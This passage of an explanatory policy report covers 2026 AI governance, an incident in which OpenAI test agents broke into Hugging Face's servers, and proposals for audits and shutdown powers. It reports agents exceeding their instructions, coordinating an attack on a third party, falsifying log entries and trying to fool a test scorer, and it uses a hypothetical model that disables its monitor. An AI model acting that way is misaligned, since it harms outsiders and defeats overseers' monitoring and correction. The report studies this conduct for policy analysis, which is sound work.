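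### Unequal treatment and pressure

Several observers suspected that the June export directive was meant to punish Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities.

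The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported, and OpenAI agreed. So officials worried about this kind of model whoever made it, though they sent Anthropic a letter threatening prosecution rather than a request. Anthropic had also described Mythos as too dangerous for general release, which made it harder for the company to object when officials reached the same conclusion. The government has good reason to publish criteria for these decisions, because without them nobody can tell how much of the difference in treatment came from the models and how much from politics.

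The directive also made the order's pathway less voluntary. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow that pathway. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

Suppose Heron would earn Northgate $1 billion a year. A ten-day delay for federal review would cost the company about $27 million, while a six-month suspension would cost it $500 million. Northgate should then accept the review, on financial grounds alone, if refusing would raise the chance of such a suspension by more than about 5.5 percentage points. Few executives who watched Anthropic in June would estimate a smaller increase.

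Pressure of this kind gets models tested, so people who want binding oversight may not object to it. But it gives a company good reason to please officials as well as to make its model safe, and these goals can differ. An administration could use the same threat to obtain better safeguards or a more favourable defence contract. A statutory licence would put more pressure on Northgate, but the statute could also specify what the company must prove and allow a judge to review a refusal.

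### Anthropic's call for a statute

Anthropic said in its statement of 12 June that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had proposed that the government be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic's position had changed since 2024, when it asked California to remove the power to penalise unsafe practices before any harm occurred.

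After the suspension, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help the testers, computing power and prompt warnings about serious bypasses. It also began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would rate a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it assists, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily people could find it. Scores would range from low for a bypass that helped with one routine task to high for a widely known one that unlocked many serious attacks at the first attempt.

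A law could tie the remedy to such a score. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the government lacks proportionate remedies. For a modest fault, the government might order a repair within a week or have the company block hacking requests entirely, and suspend the model only if that failed. Someone other than the developer would have to assign the score, because the developer has an incentive to protect its product by calling a bypass minor. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on releases, but said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

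### National security, not extinction

Biden's revoked order mentioned models that could evade human control, but Trump's order identifies covered models only by their cyber capabilities. If Heron scored just below the NSA's threshold, it would not be covered, even though it had switched off its monitor and falsified the log. Cyber risk and loss of control overlap, since a model might need to hack to escape. The framework's undefined term "national security risk" could also include loss of control, but a company cannot know whether it does. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from AI safety towards AI security, although Trump's memorandum of 5 June requires the models that national security agencies adopt to be "controllable".

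The same is true of the suspension, the federal government's strongest step so far against a frontier model. The government justified it by the risk that foreign intelligence services would use the models for hacking. No official claimed that Fable 5 might escape or that humanity was in danger. National security was easier to invoke because Congress had already passed laws about it and given agencies staff to enforce them, whereas no federal statute made anyone responsible for preventing loss of control.

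The grounds for Lutnick's letter shaped its restrictions, which distinguished people by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify its customers' nationality, it could have kept serving an American criminal but would have had to cut off a British hospital. The letter did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using both models internally or training their successors. For someone worried about loss of control, a user's nationality is irrelevant, and internal use and further training are the most dangerous stages.

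Dean Ball, a former adviser in the Trump administration, guessed that some people who fear extinction might welcome the directive because it could slow AI down. It interrupted sales for eighteen days, which is different from slowing AI down. The directive is more useful to them as evidence that an official can have a leading closed model withdrawn from the public within hours, provided that it runs on the company's own servers and the company obeys. But an official who wanted to stop a model because it had resisted its developer would have to cite a foreign threat or ask Congress for a different law.

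## Summer 2026: escaped agents and what they show about existential risk

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of the AI hosting company Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this, and the company took eight days to notice. Anthropic and AISI reported smaller incidents in their own tests. Nobody was hurt, but by September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted AI development to slow down.

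### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had authorised a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent (a model that works through a task by taking actions on a computer) had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve hidden text. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used fewer safeguards than in its products because it wanted to learn what the models could do.

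*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that, starting on 8 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, most on 11 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords and some private data. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

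Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and told the public about the attack on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. That day, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI connected the agents to the attack on 20 July and admitted its part the next day. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

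Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which did not include how well its safeguards worked or whether the agents would have done something worse. OpenAI could remove confidential details, but the three wrote that they had disclosed any important removal. The records were so long that the three relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Sol had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their counts of messages are therefore more reliable than their account of the agents' motives.

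### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. Early reports had suggested that they were trying to steal the answers to the test, and Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they had been looking for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

Many agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden text without solving the task. But they had read the research paper describing the test and inferred from it that the scorer would reject an answer obtained that way, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not actually check how an agent had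 got its answer, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

It is reassuring that Wijk and colleagues found no plan to damage Hugging Face for its own sake, and that one of the main organisers of the cheating lost interest in the attack when it turned up nothing about the test. But it is disturbing that the agents broke into a stranger's computers for the sake of a test score. The usual argument about loss of control requires only that an AI system pursue some goal, perhaps a trivial one, without regard for what it damages, and that it be too capable for people to stop. The system need not hate people. The attack is evidence that AI systems can pursue goals in this way, but much weaker evidence that people would be unable to stop them.

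### Incidents at Anthropic and AISI

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations since April, during hacking tests in which they were meant to attack only targets inside a test environment. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* describes Claude as breaking out of that environment, whereas Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured. If Anthropic left a way out by mistake, the incidents are weaker evidence of Claude's ability to escape, but they are equally good evidence of what it did outside. Anadolu Agency also reported that malicious software published by Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic investigated these incidents itself.

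AISI deliberately gave models live internet access in some of its tests, so the OpenAI and Anthropic models that took 19 unsanctioned actions there did not have to escape first.

METR has counted 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did something their users had not wanted, escaped from a test or made up results, according to The Decoder. The problem is therefore not confined to one company. But the count cannot be used to calculate how often such incidents occur, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident or how many incidents went unnoticed.

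### From disobedience to permanent loss of control

People who cite these incidents as evidence of existential risk often combine four claims, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

The best-supported claim is that AI systems can act against instructions, as they did in all the incidents above. ExploitGym's instructions limited each agent to one weakness in one practice program, and agents' written reasoning shows they recognised the attack as out of bounds. One agent stopped because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Some agents refused to take part. These incidents do not establish how often agents would disobey in ordinary use. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, attacks on infrastructure were more than 100 times rarer.

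Almost all the evidence that agents can do this together and at scale comes from the Hugging Face attack. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack joined in. They divided the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others. Wijk and colleagues thought the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have. But the agents also duplicated work and ignored one another's requests to pause. OpenAI suspects that the agents cooperated because it had rewarded them in training for working together on shared tasks. If so, it may be able to train them to be more selective about cooperating.

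There is also good evidence that developers may fail to notice warning signs. An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how significant this was, and OpenAI restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the company's report as admitting that it missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans, but OpenAI made the estimate after improving the monitors with the incident in mind.

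A future group of agents might be harder to catch. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined. The falsifications they found were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the automated scorer, not people, but agents could use the same techniques to deceive a human investigator.

None of the incidents shows that people could permanently lose control. The agents ran on computers that OpenAI owned or rented, and most of those on the message board stopped when something ended their runs early on 12 July. After Hugging Face revoked their access, some of those still running waited for it to return. For a loss of control to be permanent, the systems would have to survive attempts to switch them off, perhaps by running on computers that nobody could find, and people would have to keep failing to regain control for years.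 Breaking into networks and coordinating would help a system do this, so the incidents make that part of the scenario more credible, but they do not test whether a system could survive attempts to switch it off or stay out of human control for years.

An incident like this one should raise an estimate of the risk more if it would be surprising in a world where AI stays under control. Suppose someone puts the chance of permanent loss of control at 1 per cent. She thinks such an incident had a 90 per cent chance of happening by now if control will be lost, and a 30 per cent chance if it won't. The attack should then raise her estimate to about 3 per cent. If she thinks the incident was 90 per cent likely either way, because companies were bound to run a careless test eventually, her estimate should stay at 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, but much of the dispute between alarmed and sceptical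 readers is about how likely such an incident would be if AI were going to stay under control.

### The case for alarm

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later. Those who signed included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development, to give society "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

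The statement does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the statement and said the world would need to slow AI "at some point in the future". The signatures are therefore evidence that many insiders want the ability to slow AI, but not that they all wanted to slow it that summer.

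In his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down at once, because AI was contributing more and more to the development of its successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved group of agents could do. He conceded that the attack had done minimal economic damage. But he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet by infecting computers and keeping control of them, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

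This argument depends on capability growing faster than companies can correct the faults. Amodei also forecast a catastrophe rather than an existential disaster. He expected the damage to grow further as AI improved, but did not explain in that passage why people would never recover.

He is more persuasive on what has changed since the 2023 pause letter. He thought a pause made little sense then, because researchers couldn't learn much about deception or disobedience from such weak models. Now researchers have real examples to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments, including authoritarian ones. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express'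 *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Some of Anthropic's staff went further than Amodei. Jacob Coxon resigned that month and wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as CBS News reported. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed. Their statements show that some well-informed people believe AI could cause human extinction, but they do not explain how it would happen.

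*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published on 28 September, makes the fullest argument for why people might run out of time. Its 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, warn that if AI systems take over AI research, years of progress could take months or less. A company can copy an AI researcher as often as its computers allow, so it could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand people who now work at the frontier. *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망”* (최, 2026) reports their warning that in the extreme case people could lose control of AI and die out.

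Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on the returns to research, or r. In a simplified version of the argument, r is the number of times the automated researchers' productivity doubles whenever the total research to date doubles. If r is 1.5, one doubling of research makes them 2.8 times as productive. The next doubling requires twice as much work but takes about 71 per cent as long as the last one, and the one after that is faster again. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before, and progress slows.

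According to 董 in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the paper cites estimates of r from the history of three fields of AI research, which centre on about 1.2 to 1.9. If AI research became fully automated and r stayed in that range, progress could be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. The eight days that OpenAI took to notice the break-in would then bring as much progress as 80 days at the earlier rate.

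Past returns are an uncertain guide to future ones. The authors accept that limited hardware, research tasks that resist automation and falling returns could slow or prevent an explosion, InfoCom reports. Their best-known evidence of automation is Anthropic's own report that AI did 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

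### The case for doubt

A sceptic can accept nearly every fact in the investigators' report and conclude that the companies ran dangerous equipment carelessly and that the remedy is better engineering. OpenAI gave impossible tasks to models trained to persist, ran tens of thousands of agents at once, removed safeguards and did not switch on its best monitors. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured.

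People at Hugging Face sounded fairly calm, though they had the most reason to be angry. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, Fortune reported. His remark is good evidence against malice, but it does less to address the concern that AI systems could cause harm while pursuing some other goal.

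Carelessness also explains how the agents got out better than it explains what they did next, since a badly secured test does not by itself make a model attack a third party. If careful companies can make such mistakes under commercial pressure, any estimate of the risk should include the chance of further mistakes. Researchers told Axios that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

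Other sceptics doubt the motives of those who warn about AI. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists the view that Amodei's essay was "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", though he takes Amodei's worries at face value. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and a warning that AI is becoming enormously powerful can also be an advertisement. Alberto also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which saw an attempt to hold back China's AI industry.

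These suspicions are a good reason to discount Amodei's forecast of what agents will be able to do within a year. They are a weaker reason to doubt the account of the attack, because Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible, and OpenAI's report contains admissions that reflect badly on the company. A commercial motive also does not explain why Hinton and Bengio, who do not run AI companies, reached similar conclusions.

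### Why both sides can support some of the same rules

People who see the incidents as ordinary security failures and people who fear extinction both have reason to want companies to report them. Reports would show which mistakes recur, so that other companies could avoid them, and small failures may be the only warning before a large one. If companies had been required to report near misses, officials could have learned of OpenAI's late-May discovery weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. California's definition of a critical safety incident was too narrow to cover even the attack itself, according to the state's emergency office.

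Reports are more useful if someone checks them. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse their training data. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model behind the attack. Sceptics have as much reason as anyone to want researchers to have this access, because they could use it to establish whether a model's training or a bad test caused the behaviour.

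Rules on containment can also win support from both sides. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A law could impose similar duties on every frontier developer. These duties would cost money and interrupt some harmless experiments, but a company that tests hacking agents ought to secure its computers whether or not it believes AI could cause human extinction.

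A pause in development is much harder to agree on, because its value depends on how quickly the danger is growing and what people would do with the time. Suppose researchers need three more years to make agents reliably obey, and agents that can escape permanently are two years away. Slowing development by a year would then be very valuable. If such agents are ten years away, or if good containment will hold them, the same slowdown would delay new medicines for little benefit. If researchers need twenty years, one year is far too short, and the argument supports a long halt. The incidents of 2026 do not establish any of these figures.

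Even people alarmed about AI disagree about whether to stop or pause it. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that doing so was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He still wanted AI to advance more slowly.

### What Americans told pollsters

In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of Americans said that AI had been developing "too fast", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The article does not give the full question or the other options. It also says that the public overwhelmingly wants the government to make human control of AI a priority, but gives no percentage.

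CBS News reported the same month that nearly two-thirds of Americans in its recent polling thought government policy would probably not make sure people used AI appropriately, and a majority expected AI to take away jobs. CBS did not give the exact questions or interview dates.

These results suggest broad unease and little confidence in the government, but they are weak evidence of support for a pause. People who think AI is developing too fast may fear extinction, unemployment or a nearby data centre, and each fear would call for a different law. The AP-NORC figure also cannot show that the summer's incidents changed public opinion, since that would require answers to the same question from before July.

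## September to December 2026: proposals for audits, shutdown powers and limits on development

After the summer's incidents, President Trump got six AI companies to promise that outside auditors would check their safeguards. A panel in California and a parliamentary committee in London went further and proposed letting officials stop a dangerous model, while Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. All but the companies' promises were still proposals in early December.

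### The White House accord

Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, sets out four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently. A committee of independent board members receives all their reports and makes sure the faults get fixed.

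If Heron, the imaginary model from the company Northgate, switched off its monitor again, several groups could notice, but all of them would work for Northgate or depend on it for fees. The auditor would judge whether the controls were "operating as intended", so a weak monitor could pass, as a weak framework can in Illinois. The four layers don't require Northgate to tell the public or the government what the auditor finds. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or specify a testing method.

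Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models, Reuters reported. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, which is also the target date for the board committees' reviews. The reported schedule has no date for finishing an audit.

The accord has no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, described it as only "a start". His description is more convincing, because the accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord's main value may be political, since a company that has publicly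 accepted outside audits will find it harder to argue that a law requiring them is unreasonable.

Basu also reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but does not ask companies to give the public a similar warning. The prospectus was probably more candid because securities law punishes companies that hide serious risks from investors.

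### What the elections changed in Congress

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. More than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. Because this result combines AI with data centres, it may include voters who are angry about electricity prices but have no opinion on audits.

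Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the 56 Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need eleven Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin, a podcast host who campaigns for strict rules, thinks a bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate but expects an override to be much harder. He names Josh Hawley and John Kennedy, who both questioned Sam Altman in 2023, among the Republicans pushing for action.

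One of the bills they may consider is the FRONTIER Act, which the Democrat Lori Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan is reworking it. The new version would override only state AI laws that are less strict than its own rules, so Illinois could keep its audits. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not accepted the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The bill's text would then be stronger, but it would lose the backing of a Republican who could bring in others.

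Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, it would ban the development of superintelligence and pause AI development more generally until the United States has safety rules. AP reported that a new campaign group, Irreplaceable, wants to halt all frontier development, and that its director argues a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. That argument supports only a temporary pause, but the pause in the Sanders bill would last until the rules existed, so it could continue for years if Congress could not agree on them.

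Lawmakers have not agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones, according to AP. But Congress can do a good deal without overcoming a veto. Wiblin suggests questioning nominees before the Senate confirms them and attaching measures to bills that a president can hardly reject. For example, he would use the annual defence bill to fund the federal testing institute, whose annual budget is about what Northgate earns in two days. The institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

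Committees can also make company staff answer questions under oath, for example about how agents gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters in July. Committees can use hearings to get facts that companies would otherwise release only when and how they chose, although hearings cannot stop a model.

### California's recommendations

California may act sooner. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations from a panel of four experts, including Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. They go well beyond SB 53, the state's disclosure law, and in some ways beyond the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The main items, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* and Wiblin, are these:

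- **Standards.** The state would set minimum standards for safety and security, where SB 53 lets each developer set its own.
- **Auditors.** Auditors licensed by the state would examine models and safeguards throughout development, and the state would see their findings unredacted.
- **Incidents.** Developers would have 48 hours to report most critical incidents, instead of 15 days, and would have to report any loss of control even if nobody was hurt.
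- **Shutdown.** Each developer would have to demonstrate that it can switch its models off. If danger was imminent and the company was not acting, the state could order an immediate shutdown.
- **AI that builds AI.** Developers would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

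State standards would stop companies from loosening their duties under SB 53 by rewriting their own safety frameworks. The wider reporting duty would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which California's emergency office said was outside the current law. The panel also wants to protect contractors and former employees who raise concerns.

Developers would have to prove that they met the standards. If a developer could not, a court could bar it from further development until it did. So if an auditor could not tell whether Heron had hidden its tampering, Northgate would have to prove that Heron had not. This rule is sensible when the company holds nearly all the evidence, but it could be too harsh if no known test can establish what the company must prove.

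The legislature returns on 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". His response to the report also welcomed standards and independent verification but omitted the cap on AI research, which Wiblin considers the most important part. Wiblin expects companies to argue in court that the rules restrict free speech, reach beyond California's borders or allow shutdowns without due process.

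A law that California passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Wiblin cites evidence that AI systems might do nearly all the work of building their successors as early as summer 2027, in which case the law would come too late. An urgent bill takes effect when the governor signs it but needs two-thirds of both houses. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. Wiblin's forecast is disputed, however, and a hurried legislature may write a poor definition that companies can exploit for years. It could reduce that risk by passing the reporting duties quickly and taking longer over the cap.

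### Britain's ten gaps

*Guardrails for growth*, the House of Commons committee report, came out on the same day as California's plan and identifies ten weaknesses in British safeguards. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee found that the law:

- does not define unacceptable harms or set risk thresholds;
- gives officials no power to obtain access to models;
- does not have developers' safety claims independently verified;
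- has too few controls on training, testing, internal use and containment;
- requires no independently scrutinised assessment before a high-risk system goes into use;
- does not make developers report incidents and near misses;
- gives nobody the power to halt unsafe development or deployment;
- has too few safeguards for models whose release cannot be reversed;
- provides inadequate liability and compensation;
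- does too little to protect whistleblowers.

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. Under the bill, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. California's plan does not separate the political decision so clearly. The separation matters because a test can estimate how often Heron disables its monitor, but not what rate is acceptable. The companies currently decide that themselves. They told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they apply different thresholds.

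Prime Minister Andy Burnham has not committed to that bill. At the end of November he announced a Cabinet committee on AI and called for international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. These aims overlap with those of the committee discussed earlier, but that committee had said ministers must not delay safeguards at home while they pursue agreement abroad.

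The Labour MP Alex Sobel has gone further with a private member's bill to prohibit superintelligence. The bill is unlikely to make much progress without the government's support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

The table compares the main plans as they stood in early December 2026. Only the accord is in operation.

| Plan | Outside checks | Power to stop a model | Treatment of AI that builds AI |
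|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Auditor hired by the company | None | No specific limit |
| FRONTIER Act, as reportedly revised | Audits of AI-led development | None reported | Disclosure and audits |
| California's recommendations | Auditors licensed by the state | Emergency shutdown order | Quarterly reports and a possible cap |
| Commons committee's report | Verification required by a regulator | Pause training, block deployment or suspend a service | Controls on training and internal use |
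| Sanders and Casar's bill | Left to later safety rules | Ban on superintelligence | General pause until rules exist |

### Suing under existing law

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI the week Newsom published the recommendations, without waiting for a new statute. The suit seeks to make the company legally responsible for the cyberattacks that its agents had carried out, Jefferson Public Radio reported.

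A lawsuit has some advantages over a new regulator because the court already exists, can order a company to hand over documents, and doesn't need the president or a legislature to approve the case. If Bonta wins, every developer will have a financial reason to contain its tests better. But the court must first decide how far a company is liable for something its AI agents did without instructions. OpenAI can argue that nobody there intended the attack, and Bonta can point to the warning signs that staff missed in May.

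Lawsuits work better for harms of this size than for existential ones, because OpenAI can pay damages and Hugging Face still exists to give evidence. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) notes that when a business builds a product on another company's model, a court may also struggle to separate the model's faults from the business's mistakes. Compulsory insurance could guarantee that money is available, but Lorica doubts that insurers could price a risk with so little history.

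### Who chooses the auditor

Under the White House accord and the Illinois law, developers hire their own auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories to keep getting work. Lorica compares this arrangement to that of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the banks whose securities they rated and gave top grades to many securities that later failed.

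California's panel would let the state revoke an auditor's licence for insufficient independence or expertise. Whether that would deter dishonesty depends on how often the state would catch a dishonest auditor. Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $500,000 a year from Northgate and learns that Heron can switch off its monitor. If the auditor reports this, Northgate hires someone more lenient, and the auditor loses ten years' profit, or $5 million. If it keeps quiet, there is a 5 per cent chance that the state finds out and revokes its licence, which would cost it $40 million. Keeping quiet therefore costs the auditor $2 million on average, less than the $5 million it would lose by reporting. In this example, the threat of revocation deters the auditor only if the chance of discovery is above 12.5 per cent, which the state might achieve by sending a second auditor to repeat some of the work.

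The panel also suggests that officials consider assigning auditors themselves. Northgate could still pay, but it could not replace an auditor for being strict, so honesty would no longer cost the auditor $5 million. This is a better remedy than revocation because it removes the temptation rather than relying on catching those who give in to it. However, officials may assign someone who knows less about the model than an auditor Northgate would have picked.

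Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products against independent standards. Manufacturers pay for those tests too, so payment alone does not explain why the rating agencies failed. A laboratory can observe whether a product catches fire, whereas a rating is a prediction that may take years to disprove. Auditors can likewise test whether Heron's monitor can be switched off, but a judgement that Heron will never escape human control is a prediction, as a rating is. Legislators can therefore trust auditors more with specific tests than with general assurances.

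There are also too few qualified evaluators to examine every laboratory in depth, according to Wiblin, and companies recruit from the same small group. Tino Cuéllar, who welcomed California's report on behalf of Anthropic, had worked on the expert report that inspired SB 53. This is not improper, but an evaluator who hopes to work for Anthropic has a reason to be lenient, even if the state assigns the audit. Requiring auditors to wait before joining a company they have examined would help, but it might discourage good people from becoming auditors.

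### When to order a shutdown

Longer shutdowns cost more. Suppose Heron earns Northgate $1 billion a year and its customers lose $20 million for every day without it. A three-day shutdown then costs about $68 million. If officials fear that Heron will do $10 billion of damage in those days, and a shutdown would prevent it, the order is worthwhile when the probability of that damage is above about 0.7 per cent. An 18-day shutdown, as long as the one Washington imposed on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June, would cost about $409 million. To be worthwhile for preventing the same damage, it would require a probability above about 4 per cent.

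This suggests that a law should let officials act for a few days on limited evidence and make them justify anything longer to a judge. Such a law would also answer much of the due process objection, since a company that had acted safely would get its model back quickly. Hospitals and other customers that cannot do without Heron for three days would need a substitute.

The same calculation does not work for extinction, because even a tiny probability would justify an order, and an official could imagine that much risk from any capable model. The law would therefore have to specify what counts as evidence. Officials might have to show that the model had copied itself outside the company's computers, resisted a shutdown test or hidden an attack from its developer. A high score on a hacking test would not be enough, because it measures only ability.

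California's plan would allow the kill switch to be used only if danger was imminent and the company was not already acting. Those conditions suit an attack in progress better than they suit existential risk. If Heron wrote false entries in its log for months while Northgate used it to train a successor, the danger might never look imminent. Northgate could also claim that opening an investigation counted as acting. The wider reporting duty and the cap on AI research are better suited to a slow loss of control, which is a reason not to treat the kill switch as the centre of the plan.

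A kill switch may also fail when officials need it. California's proposal would require developers to test whether a model could resist being turned off or copy its weights elsewhere, and whether outsiders could gain access to the shutdown controls. An attacker who took over Northgate's switch, for example, could cut off every hospital that relied on Heron.

Britain's government rejected a kill switch before the Commons committee reported. Mondaq argues that a kill switch can work only with international agreement on when and how to use it. That is too strong, because California could order a company within its borders to stop without such an agreement. The claim is more accurate for Britain, which could block access to an American model but not switch off servers in Texas.

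### Measuring AI that builds AI

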